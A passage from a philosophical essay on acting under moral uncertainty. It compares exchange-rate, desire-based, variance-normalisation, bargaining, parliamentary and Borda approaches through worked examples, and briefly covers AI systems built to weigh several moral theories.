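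That condition is controversial when it concerns people. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve compare giving Antonio and Leonore 20 units of good each with tossing a coin to decide who gets 31 and who gets 10. The coin toss gives each an expected 20.5, so both have better prospects with it, but an egalitarian may reject it because it is certain to leave one much worse off than the other. Riedener finds no parallel objection for theories. Antonio and Leonore are both affected by the result, whereas at most one of two rival theories is true, so it isn't unfair for an option to do well on one and badly on the other.

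I find the conditions that require complete rankings harder to accept. The theorem applies only to theories that satisfy the axioms, and it assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, however strange. Riedener himself doubts this and thinks some theories can be compared only roughly.

### Deliberating towards a rate

The theorem does not determine what Clara's exchange rates should be, since any positive numbers satisfy it. She could decide, without violating any axiom, that pleasure would be 113.27 times as valuable if beauty had value too. Worse, a man with very low credence in the view that he is an Übermensch, for whom it is best to do as he pleases, could choose a rate at which that view always determined what he should do.

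Riedener starts with judgements that hardly anyone would dispute. Suppose we have a credence of 0.99 that the welfare of all animals matters and 0.01 that only human welfare does. We can give a million mammals long and happy lives but cause one person a hangnail, or spare the person and let the mammals live in agony. Surely it is better to help the mammals. This judgement limits the exchange rate, because it implies that the hangnail, if only humans matter, is less than 99 times as bad as the agony of a million mammals if all animals matter. The limit is very loose, but a sceptic who denies that any such comparisons are true has to reject even that.

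To get closer, Riedener turns to norms for reasonable belief. He does not think that these norms help us discover exchange rates that were there all along. On his view, which he calls constructivism, the correct rates simply are those that an uncertain person would reach if she deliberated ideally. He suggests three norms, without insisting on their exact form:

- Simplicity: other things being equal, prefer simpler sets of credences. It is simpler for Clara to suppose that pleasure is worth the same on both theories than to suppose that it is worth 113.27 times as much on one.
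- Conservatism: when new evidence arrives, change your mind as little as it allows. If Clara used to think that only pleasure mattered, evidence for the value of beauty gives her no reason to revise her opinion of pleasure.
- Coherence: prefer credences that support one another, including your beliefs about why you might have been wrong. If Clara thinks she may simply have been blind to beauty, this does not suggest that she was also wrong about pleasure.

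These norms also apply to theories with much less in common. Consider a man who long believed that only pleasure matters but now leans towards a theory on which what matters is keeping promises, helping others and not lying or stealing. Kindness is good on both theories, so Simplicity suggests treating it as equally good on both. But if lying is far worse than a lack of kindness on the new theory, he would then have to admit that he may have been enormously wrong about lying. Conservatism suggests giving kindness a smaller value on the new theory, so that his possible mistake is less drastic. What Coherence suggests depends on how he explains the mistake. If he thinks he overrated kindness because he received so little of it as a child, he should lower its value. If he thinks he mistook the badness of harming people for a mere rule, he should treat harm as worse instead. He should not expect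 to learn exactly how much pain is as bad as a broken promise.

The right exchange rate can therefore depend on a person's history, which is awkward. Suppose Leila and Marcus both used to believe that elephants matter as much as humans, and both now have equal credence in that view and in the quarter view. Leila suspects that she has been sentimental about elephants. If the quarter view is true, she overrated them, so she should hold the value of a human's pain constant, which favours sparing two elephants over one human. Marcus suspects that years of fieldwork have hardened him towards people. If the quarter view is true, he underrated humans, so he should hold the value of an elephant's pain constant and spare the human. Leila and Marcus agree about elephants, humans and all the probabilities, but they should press different buttons because they suspect different errors in their earlier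 views.

Riedener accepts that rates can vary in this way. In his view, Leila and Marcus each have credence in a different version of the quarter view, so there is no single fact they disagree about. He also points out that on every standard theory of belief, people may reasonably start with different credences. This is only partly reassuring, because two people who start with different opinions about a coin will come to agree after enough tosses, whereas Leila and Marcus may never agree, however much research is done on elephants. Marcus's fieldwork may also seem irrelevant to whether the human waiting for help should get it. Still, Riedener can explain more comparisons than Tarsney can, without a universal scale.

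### What would you want if it were true?

Makins proposes to compare an agent's desires instead of the values that theories provide. She asks how much she would want each option, all things considered, on the supposition that a given theory is true. If d(A | T) is the strength of that desire, she should choose an option with the highest expected desirability:

ED(A) = Σ P(T) × d(A | T)

Suppose the lottery winner thinks that, if the impartial theory were true, she would want to fund the charity with a strength of 70 and to help her relatives with a strength of 40. If the family theory were true, the figures would be 20 and 80. Her credences in the two theories are 0.4 and 0.6, so funding the charity has an expected desirability of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20, or 40. Helping her relatives has 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80, or 64, so she should help her relatives. All four strengths measure her own desires,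 so she doesn't need to convert between units. She can do the same for any theory that she can imagine to be true, even a commandment against lying that includes no numbers.

The method requires her to compare desires across suppositions, which Bradley thinks we cannot do. Makins defends such comparisons with the trip to the beach and an analogy to belief. We can meaningfully ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive skin test. But probability has a scale with fixed ends at 0 and 1, while desire has no strongest possible degree that could fix its scale. The winner's choices cannot supply a scale either, because, like the farmer's bets on the drought, they reveal only the product of a credence and the strength of a desire. Makins therefore has to treat desirability as a real psychological quantity that people can judge by introspection.

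I think people can often compare how much they would want different things under different suppositions, at least roughly. For example, a man may know that he would want a job in Leeds, if his sister still lived there, far more than a picnic tomorrow, if it turned out sunny. Bradley's doubt is a reason to distrust precise figures such as 70 and 40, but not to give up on the comparison.

The more serious worry is that Makins answers a different question. Suppose the second angler imagines that a fish's pain matters a great deal and finds that he would still rather keep fishing. Makins's rule then favours fishing, however likely it is that the pain matters. Makins accepts this result because his account is of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well our choices serve our aims, whatever those are. He adds that almost everyone compromises between morality and self-interest, whereas the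 formula MacAskill and colleagues defend suits only people whose desires match the moral stakes exactly.

This is a reasonable account of how an indifferent angler should pursue his aims, but it isn't enough for a conscientious one. He wants his desire to stop fishing to be as strong as the fish's pain would warrant, and he is unsure how strong that is. If he imagines that the pain matters and notices a desire of strength 70, he will wonder whether it ought to be 7 or 700. To answer that, he has to know how much is at stake on one theory compared with another, which is what he was trying to find out.

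## Can every theory simply be given an equal say?

There may be no fact for the second angler to find about how much is at stake on one theory compared with another, but he still has to decide whether to go on fishing. Some philosophers suggest that he stop looking for an exchange rate and borrow from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision. An election can settle the bus route without anyone measuring whether Priya cares more about it than Tom, because each has one vote. On this approach, moral theories are the voters, and the agent's credence in a theory determines how many votes it has.

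Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in 2000 and defended it as a principle of fair competition among theories. Fairness is an odd justification, because a theory such as utilitarianism can't be treated unfairly. And if a choice really matters less on one theory than on another, a rule that hides this is inaccurate. MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection where theories are comparable. Where they aren't, there are no true differences in stakes to hide, but the agent still has to choose a unit. Giving theories an equal say is supposed to prevent a careless choice of unit from letting one theory determine the decision, as total utilitarianism did in Hedden's population example.

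### Equal ranges and equal variances

Nora inherited her aunt's savings after promising to spend them on repairing the organ in the village church. She could keep the promise (A), pay for a year of breakfasts at a homeless shelter's north kitchen (B), pay for the same breakfasts at its south kitchen (C), or leave the money in the bank (D). All that matters on the promise theory is whether she keeps her word, while all that matters on the need theory is how many hungry people she feeds.

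| | Promise theory (0.48) | Need theory (0.52) |
|---|---|---|
| A: organ | 1 | 0 |
| B: north kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| C: south kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| D: bank | 0 | 0 |

Lockhart's rule gives the theories equal ranges. It rescales each theory's numbers so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1:

R(x) = (CW(x) − min) / (max − min)

Nora then weights the rescaled numbers by her credences and adds them up. Her numbers already run from 0 to 1, so the organ scores 0.48 and the breakfasts score 0.52 at either kitchen. She should pay for breakfasts.

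Sepielli complained that this rule is arbitrary. Why equalise the distance from the worst option to the best, and not, say, the distance from the average to the best? The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar objection in 1970 to the same rule for comparing people, and his alternative amounts to equalising the distance from the worst option to the average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend another rule, which gives the theories equal variances. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its n values from their mean, μ:

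σ² = (1/n) × Σ (CW(x) − μ)²

Dividing a theory's numbers by σ, the standard deviation, gives it a variance of 1. Nora's decision depends on which of these four rules she uses:

| What the rule equalises | Divide promise theory by | Divide need theory by | Organ | Breakfasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (range) | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Average to best | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Worst to average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.92 | 1.04 |
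| Variance | 0.433 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.04 |

The main argument for variance uses the idea of a flat theory, on which all options are equally good. A flat theory never affects a decision, so MacAskill and colleagues measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest flat one. With each option's value as a coordinate, the squared distance from a flat theory that gives every option the value c is Σ (CW(x) − c)². This is smallest when c is the theory's mean, where it equals nσ² for n options. Theories are therefore equally far from flat exactly when their variances are equal. Before any adjustment, Nora's promise theory is 0.87 from flat and her need theory is 1, because the need theory divides the options two against two while the promise theory separates only one from the rest. Equalising the distances strengthens the promise theory by about 15 per cent, which is enough to change the result.

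The argument for equal variances relies on the ordinary straight-line measure of distance. If we instead measured distance by the largest gap between a theory's values and the flat theory's, the same reasoning would support equal ranges. If we added up the absolute gaps, it would support equalising the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord acknowledge that reasonable assumptions lead to each of these rules. Their second argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent will divide her credence, and then raise her credence in one theory very slightly. Theories have an equal say if this change would improve the expected result by the same amount whichever theory we chose, judged by that theory's own standard. This argument can support equal variances or a rule based on the average difference between pairs of options. Variance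 is the only rule that both arguments support, so they tentatively prefer it. One of their collaborators writes more bluntly in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense" the search for a principled method failed.

A better reason to prefer equalising variances is that equalising ranges can give one theory far too much influence. A woman could save her family of four by lying to a murderer at the door. She has a little credence in an absolutist theory, on which lying is as wrong as anything can be. Otherwise she accepts a utilitarian theory on which the best possible option saves 10 billion lives and the worst condemns 10 billion people to lives of agony. Suppose we equalise the ranges over all possible options and treat a life of agony as being as bad as a saved life is good. Saving her family is then worth only one five-billionth of the utilitarian range, while the wrongness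 of lying spans the whole absolutist range. On this approach, she should let her family die unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion. Equalising variances gives the absolutist theory less weight, because a theory that puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other has a large variance for its range.

We could also avoid this result by considering only the options she actually has, but then moral hedging disappears when there are only two. Each theory then has just one gap in value between the options, and both rules make all such gaps equal, so the agent must follow whichever theory is more likely. The lottery winner gives her money to her relatives, and the man who doubts that he may eat meat orders the steak, however terrible a wrong that might be. Hedging is possible only when there are more options. Susan, who can split her drug between the human and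 the chimpanzee, should still do so, because with equal ranges splitting scores 0.97 and each of her other options scores 0.5.

### The second kitchen

Suppose the south kitchen closes and Nora loses option C. The promise theory gives the three remaining options the values 1, 0 and 0, and the need theory gives them 0, 1 and 0, so both now have a standard deviation of 0.471. The organ scores 1.02 and the breakfasts score 1.10, so Nora should pay for breakfasts at the north kitchen. With both kitchens open, equalizing the variances favoured the organ, even though the south kitchen only added another way to feed the same people for the same money.

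This happens because another good option on the need theory spreads its values more evenly between 0 and 1, which raises its variance relative to the promise theory's and so reduces its weight under the rule. With one kitchen, Nora should repair the organ only if her credence in the promise theory is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 46.4 per cent with two kitchens and to 41.4 per cent with a very large number. Equalising the theories' ranges avoids this problem, because the best and worst values stay the same however many options share them.

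MacAskill and colleagues reply that we should use a measure, which gives each option a size. The sizes add up to 1, and splitting an option splits its size. If "pay for breakfasts" has a size of one third, the north and south kitchens might each have a sixth. If we weight each value by its option's size, both theories' variances stay the same as in the three-option case, and Nora should pay for breakfasts whether one kitchen is open or two.

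But if the second kitchen is a separate option rather than a more detailed description of the first, we might give all four options a size of one quarter, and the organ wins again. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that a measure solves the problem only for redescribed options. Adding a true duplicate increases the total size of the options that resemble it, so it can still change the decision. He also endorses Marcus Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies the measure except the need to rescue the theory. This seems right as things stand, because nothing in the promise theory, the need theory or Nora's credences determines how large the option of feeding people is.

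Hopeless options cause similar trouble. In an example from *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019), Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether animals matter morally. He has three serious applications: cash for poor communities, leaflets promoting veganism, and a project to eradicate a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. A fourth applicant proposes to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals in the hope of curing migraine.

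| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease project | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and gives them equal ranges, he should fund the disease project when there are three applications, because it scores 0.7 and each of the others scores 0.5. Adding the application for rat experiments increases the range of the all-animals theory from 10 to 70, so the differences in value it assigns among the first three count for much less. Cash now scores 0.93 and the disease project 0.91. Equal variances produce the same reversal. It is absurd that an application Abdullah would never fund should determine which of the others he funds.

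One remedy is to leave out any option that another option beats on one theory and at least matches on every other. This removes the rat experiments and Nora's option of leaving the money in the bank. Equal variances then favour breakfasts whether she has one kitchen or two. But duplicates can still change the result when an agent has three or more serious and distinct options.

### Which options should count?

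We could make the rules less sensitive to which options are available by comparing theories over all possible options. Philosophers call this the broad version of a rule, and the version that considers only the available options the narrow one. In the book, MacAskill and his colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, partly because nobody has any idea where repairing an organ ranks among everything a person could conceivably do. In the article, however, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer the broad version, partly because narrow rules can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate choices.

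The broad version makes equal ranges impossible for some theories. On total utilitarianism, we can always improve a world by adding another happy person, so no option is best and the theory has no range to equalise. A measure can give such a theory a finite variance, but only if it assigns small enough sizes to extreme options. Suppose options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on have sizes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mean and variance are then both 2. If the options are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on instead, the mean is infinite and we cannot rescale the theory. The measure therefore determines both whether total utilitarianism can have an equal say and how strong its say is.

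Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would base the broad version on the probabilities the agent should assign, before considering any evidence, to facing different sets of options. These fundamental priors give the measure a meaning, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now could depend on them. It is also hard to see how Nora could work out what hers are.

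### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a different comparison, in which moral theories negotiate like people who must agree on a joint plan. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, with each theory's bargaining power set by the agent's credence in it. The agent chooses the option with the highest value of:

N(A) = Π (CW(A, T) − d(T))^P(T)

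Π means that we multiply the results for all the theories together. d(T) is the value, on theory T, of the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the negotiations failed. An option qualifies only if no theory ranks it below that point. The formula needs no exchange rate, because multiplying all of one theory's numbers by 100 increases every option's product by the same factor, so the options stay in the same order.

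For Nora, let the disagreement point be the worst available result on each theory, which is 0 on both. Repairing the organ achieves nothing on the need theory, and paying for breakfasts achieves nothing on the other theory, so each option has a product of 0. But the rule also allows lotteries. If Nora repairs the organ with probability q and otherwise pays for breakfasts, the product is q^0.48 × (1 − q)^0.52, which is highest when q is 0.48, so she should use a random device that gives the organ a 48 per cent chance. Opening or closing the second kitchen doesn't change this result, so bargaining avoids the problem that undermined equal variances.

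It has another problem instead. There is usually a fact about what will happen if a union and an employer fail to agree, but there is no such fact when Nora deliberates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including the worst result on each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it. The choice matters because a party with more to lose from failure has a weaker position. Suppose we decide that if the negotiations failed, Nora would spend the money on something her aunt hated, which has a value of −0.5 on the promise theory and 0 on the need theory. The organ's chance then falls from 48 to 22 per cent. If the value on the promise theory were −1, the organ would have no chance.

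Abdullah's rat experiments can change the result here in the same way. If we set the disagreement point at the value each theory gives to its worst application, adding the rat experiments lowers that point and moves the bargaining solution from the disease project to cash. To prevent this, we again have to exclude options that nobody should take seriously.

Many people who are unsure which of two causes is better want to give something to each. If every pound does as much good as the last, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours giving everything to one cause unless the two tie, while bargaining can still support a split. But bargaining supports a lottery just as strongly. If Nora could spend 48 per cent of the money on the organ and the rest on breakfasts, this would score no higher under the formula than a lottery with a 48 per cent chance of spending it all on the organ and a 52 per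 cent chance of spending it all on breakfasts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin for the whole sum, so the formula doesn't capture why they want to compromise.

Their strongest objection is about how many decisions we consider together. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation decision matters far more than the killing decision, and a common-sense theory, on which the reverse is true.

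| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers the decisions separately, bargaining implies that she should toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, she should let the two people die and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on both theories and is obviously better. But Jenny will make thousands of other decisions, and she can't consider them all at once. Equal ranges and equal variances have the same problem if we apply them only to the options at hand, because each decision comes out as a tie when she considers it alone. An exchange rate that stayed fixed from one decision to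 the next would avoid this problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better than bargaining.

### A parliament in the head

Nick Bostrom suggested a less formal model in 2006, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops it. The agent imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, under which an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning. A majority can't ignore the other delegates under this rule, so it has a reason to negotiate.

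They describe Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her parliament has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, 30 who also care about pigs but not clams, 10 who care about all animals, and 20 who think it is always wrong to eat pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would order the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. In the parliament, the 40 human-welfare delegates would lose only a slightly nicer dinner by giving up the pie, while most of the others regard eating it as a serious wrong. The 40 could reasonably trade their votes on dinner for support on something that matters more to human welfare, such as where Kira gives her money.

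In this way, stakes can influence the result without anyone comparing them across theories, because each delegate only has to weigh dinner against other matters on their own theory. The parliament also supplies the disagreement point that bargaining lacked. If the talks fail, the vote goes ahead, which for Nora means a lottery with a 48 per cent chance of the organ. That chance stays the same however the need theory's delegates divide their votes between the two kitchens, whereas under an ordinary vote for the most popular option, they could split 26 to 26 and lose to the organ's 48.

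However, the model leaves much unspecified. Real parliaments have rules about who may propose a motion and which motions belong together, and different rules can produce different deals. Newberry and Ord would rely on common sense to set the agenda. Kira also has to guess how an imaginary negotiation would end, and she may be tempted to imagine that it favors the pie. If it ends with no deal, proportional chances voting makes the choice by lottery. That is harmless when the choice is about dinner, but it would be alarming if a doctor used a lottery to decide whether to end a patient's life.

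### Voting on a runaway trolley

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built two voting rules into agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They replaced the single reward with separate scores for a utilitarian theory, which counts all harm, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm the agent causes. They tested the agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person.

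Under the rule they call Nash voting, each theory has an equal budget of votes for each run of the simulation. A separate learner for each theory decides how to spend the budget, the program weights the votes by credence, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the rule is different from Nash bargaining. Under variance voting, the learners have no strategy to choose. The program works out how much future value each action a has on each theory, given the situation s, and chooses the action with the highest value of:

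Σ P(T) × (Q(s, a, T) − μ(s, T)) / σ(T)

Here, Q is that future value and μ is its average over the available actions. The term σ(T) comes from averaging the theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, so the rule is closer to the broad version than to the narrow one, and it can give some situations more weight than others.

In the basic trolley problem, the number of people in danger did not affect the outcome of Nash voting, because each learner put its whole vote budget on its preferred action and the theory with the higher credence always won. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing how serious the second would be, the learners sometimes saved votes in the first, and the stakes began to affect the outcome. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the outcome in both versions.

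In another environment, the agent could compromise between the theories by diverting the trolley onto two people (−2 on the utilitarian theory, −1 on the deontological one). It could also push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 and −4) or do nothing (−X and 0). Apart from a few training errors, Nash voting never chose the compromise, because whichever theory had the higher credence could secure the option it ranked highest. Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

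Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday button, with a value of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never pressed the button, but in many cases its presence changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. We can see why by applying equal variances to a single choice with five people on the track. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 50 per cent. With the button, that threshold rises to about 89 per cent, because the difference between one death and five is small compared with doomsday. Nash voting did not have this problem. The button has the same effect as Abdullah's rat experiments, and Ecoffet and Lehman were not confident that removing hopeless options would work in more complicated environments.

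A later system learned its moral scores from text instead of using scores written by hand. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) trained language models on collections of judgements about utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the three theories equal credence and divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation over the available actions. They used only the available actions because they found it hard to choose a representative set of all actions. The combined scores agreed to some extent with common-sense morality.

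This system could handle ordinary sentences instead of a few squares on a grid, but it ranked actions one choice at a time and did not plan ahead. Its scores are also questionable measures of choiceworthiness. The deontological score is the model's probability that an action is permissible, which can be very low even for a trivial wrong. The utilitarian score comes from paid online workers' judgements of how pleasant a situation is for the person described in it, and ignores everyone else. Dividing these scores by their standard deviation gives the three models equal influence, but it does not make them accurate representations of the theories.

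## What if a theory has no numbers, or forbids some acts absolutely?

Expected choiceworthiness, equal ranges and equal variances all require a number for every option under each theory, and those numbers must form an interval scale. Many moral views provide no such scale.

Some views fail because they break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, on which the usual construction of an interval scale depends. Riedener imagines two people, Care and Helen, who both have a claim to an indivisible good. Care's claim is twice as strong, so giving the good to Care would be fairer than giving it to Helen. But many people would think it fairer still to hold a lottery that gives Care a two-thirds chance and Helen a one-third chance, in proportion to their claims. This ranking breaks the independence axiom, because the lottery differs from giving the good to Care only in the third of cases where Helen gets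 it, and that outcome is less fair. This view of fairness is precise, but no utility function can represent it.

### Theories that only rank

A theory may also rank options without implying anything about the size of the gaps between them. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's ethics plausibly does this. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. But they think it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, whether the gap between murder and lying is bigger than the gap between lying and failing to help.

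If all of an agent's theories rank options without assigning them numbers, a recommended approach is the voting method named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it, minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by her credence in the theory and adds the results.

Suppose Omar runs the kitchen of a care home and discovers that a colleague has been taking food home for his children. Omar could report the colleague (A), speak to him privately (B) or say nothing (C). Omar has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that puts honesty first and ranks the options A-B-C, 0.35 in a theory of loyalty that ranks them C-B-A, and 0.25 in a theory of compassion that ranks them B-C-A.

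| | Honesty (0.4) | Loyalty (0.35) | Compassion (0.25) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report him | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| B: speak to him | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| C: say nothing | −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.8 + 0.7 + 0 = −0.1 |

Reporting the colleague is the option most likely to be best, so My Favourite Theory favours it. But Omar also thinks it 60 per cent likely to be the worst of the three, whereas speaking to him privately can't be the worst. The Borda rule takes account of this and favours the private talk.

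The talk would also win two-way contests, by 60 per cent to 40 against reporting and by 65 to 35 against silence. Voting theorists often want a rule that elects any candidate who beats every other one. MacAskill and colleagues reject such rules for moral doubt, because when an agent's credence in a theory rises, the rules can switch to an option that the theory ranks lower. Their example is Jane, a military commander who has four plans for getting aid through enemy territory and takes five moral theories seriously. The strictest theory, in which her credence is 1/16, ranks going in moderately armed first, arming her soldiers heavily second, bombing a munitions factory third and bombing a hospital last. One popular rule of this type selects the plan whose worst two-way defeat is smallest. Under this rule, Jane should arm her soldiers heavily. But if new arguments raise her credence in the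 strict theory to 1/4, she should bomb the factory, which that theory ranks lower. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves her from bombing the hospital to arming her soldiers heavily, which the strict theory ranks higher. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects the winner of all the two-way contests can go wrong in the way Jane's first rule does.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, objects that the Borda rule treats rankings as if they contained information about the gaps between options. For Omar, moving an option from last place to second adds as much to its score as moving it from second place to first. If the theory of honesty implies nothing about gaps, it gives no support to equal steps. If we scored the middle option at −1.9 instead of 0 on the theories of honesty and loyalty, their rankings would be the same, but speaking to the colleague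 would score −0.925 and come last. Equal steps may be a fair guess at how strongly thousands of voters in an election feel on average, but it is much harder to see why they should hold for Omar's three theories.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the Borda rule's equal steps between ranks with a condition they call Cancellation. Under this condition, all the options are equally appropriate if, for every pair, the agent thinks each option equally likely to be the better one. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in the order A-B-C and 0.5 in the order C-B-A would then have no reason to favour B. We might prefer B as a compromise, but they liken this to risk aversion and reply that an agent who is neutral about risk elsewhere should be neutral here too. The comparison works only if B lies halfway between A and C, and we can't learn this from either ranking. The Borda rule is therefore a reasonable guess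 when the gaps between options have sizes the agent doesn't know, but it is harder to defend when a theory only ranks the options and there are no such sizes.

Perhaps no credible theory is like that. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of someone who can donate $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. A merely ordinal theory ranks these from best to worst, but it cannot imply that the smaller donation is a little worse than the larger one while the bombing is a lot worse than either. This is absurd, and it may never be rational to give such a theory any credence. The same doubt applies to MacAskill and colleagues' reading of Kant, since it would be a strange Kantian who could not say that murdering a neighbour is much worse than lying to him about his haircut. Most theories that seem merely ordinal probably contain some information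 about gaps, though not enough for an interval scale. (Makins's method can include even a theory with no gaps at all, because it measures the agent's desires.)

### Options that a theory cannot compare

In an example MacAskill and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a woman could become a clarinettist or a philosopher. Being an outstanding clarinettist would be better than being a mediocre philosopher, but if she would be excellent at either, there may be no fact about which is better. The two careers need not be equally good. If they were, an extra £100 for the clarinettist would make music the better choice, and it doesn't seem to.

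We can represent her situation by giving the theory a set of functions instead of one. *The Hard Problem* calls this imprecise choiceworthiness and compares it to the latitude of Chile, which ranges from 17 to 56 degrees south, so there is no exact latitude to be unsure about. One option is better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number.

| | One function | Another function |
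|---|---|---|
| Clarinettist with an extra £100 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Clarinettist | 3 | 1 |
| Philosopher | 1 | 3 |

Both functions rank music with the extra money above music without it, but they do not both rank it above philosophy. The same thing can happen without moral doubt, as when a diner torn between a Taiwanese restaurant and an Indian one is still torn after the Taiwanese restaurant offers a dollar off.

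Decision theorists disagree about how to choose when there are several functions. Three of their rules carry over to moral doubt:

- V-admissibility, which comes from Isaac Levi's work, permits any option that has the highest expected choiceworthiness on at least one function.
- Intersection maximisation, which Amartya Sen defended, permits an option unless some single alternative beats it on every function.
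- Γ-maximin ("gamma maximin") finds each option's lowest expected choiceworthiness on any function, and picks the option for which this lowest figure is highest.

There is also an optimistic rule that uses the highest figure, and a family of rules that mix the two.

Riedener provides a foundation for using sets of functions. He drops the completeness axiom, keeps versions of the others, and adds a few conditions, including that some outcome is at least as good as every other and some outcome is at least as bad as every other. He proves that an agent who satisfies these axioms and conditions must judge one option at least as good as another exactly when the first option's expected value is at least as high on every function in a certain set. Comparisons across theories can also be rough. The agent might hold that a loss on one theory is two to five times as bad as a loss on another.

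Rough comparisons are often good enough. Clara was choosing between a clinic that would produce 10 units of welfare and a park that would produce 6 of welfare and 7 of beauty. Suppose that, if beauty has value, a unit of it is worth somewhere between 0.8 and 1.25 units of welfare, and there is no more exact rate. If Clara's credence that beauty has value is q, the park's expected choiceworthiness lies between 6 + 5.6q and 6 + 8.75q. The clinic is better at every rate in that range if q is below about 46 per cent, and the park is better at every rate if q is above about 71 per cent. Between those figures, neither is better. The exact rate gave Clara a single tipping point of 57 per cent, so the rough rate changes the verdict only between those two figures.

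### Which function goes with which?

In Clara's case, only one theory was imprecise. When two theories are imprecise, we also have to decide how to combine their functions. Suppose an agent has equal credence in theories T1 and T2, and two functions represent each theory. These numbers give the same averages as an example in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*.

| | T1, function a | T1, function b | T2, function c | T2, function d |
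|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Option B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If we pair a with c and b with d, A's expected choiceworthiness is 4.5 on the first pair and 0 on the second, while B's is 1 and 2. Each option has the higher value on one pair, so V-admissibility permits both. If we instead pair a with d and b with c, A's expected choiceworthiness is 2.5 and 2, while B's is 1.5 on both pairs, so only A is permissible. But a theory that is vague about its own values provides no basis for pairing its functions with a rival theory's, and even an agreed unit for the two theories would not settle the pairing.

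We could include all four pairs instead of choosing among them. B is then permissible again, because it wins when b goes with d. This makes the rules more permissive, and sometimes it misrepresents what the agent believes. Suppose she is sure that either generosity or thrift matters, in addition to happiness, and is considering a small gift that would be both generous and thrifty. If we include every pair, the gift will get almost no credit for either generosity or thrift on one of them, and V-admissibility will let her choose something that merely produces slightly more happiness.

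Another approach is to ignore the functions and look only at the lowest and highest value each theory gives an option. But under a rule that compares the lowest values, the clarinettist should take up music for the sake of £100, since 1.1 is more than 1.

*The Hard Problem* favours leaving theories out. The agent considers hypotheses about the options themselves, such as "this is indeterminately good, but definitely worse than that", and decides how they compare while stating them. As before, this would suit Inti better than Extani. Riedener's theorem also avoids the question, because each of his functions covers all the theories at once. The agent's overall judgements determine which functions are in the set, so somebody with few such judgements will have a very large set. Ordinary doubt about facts does not raise the problem, because one person evaluates every outcome and each of her functions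 already covers both rain and sunshine.

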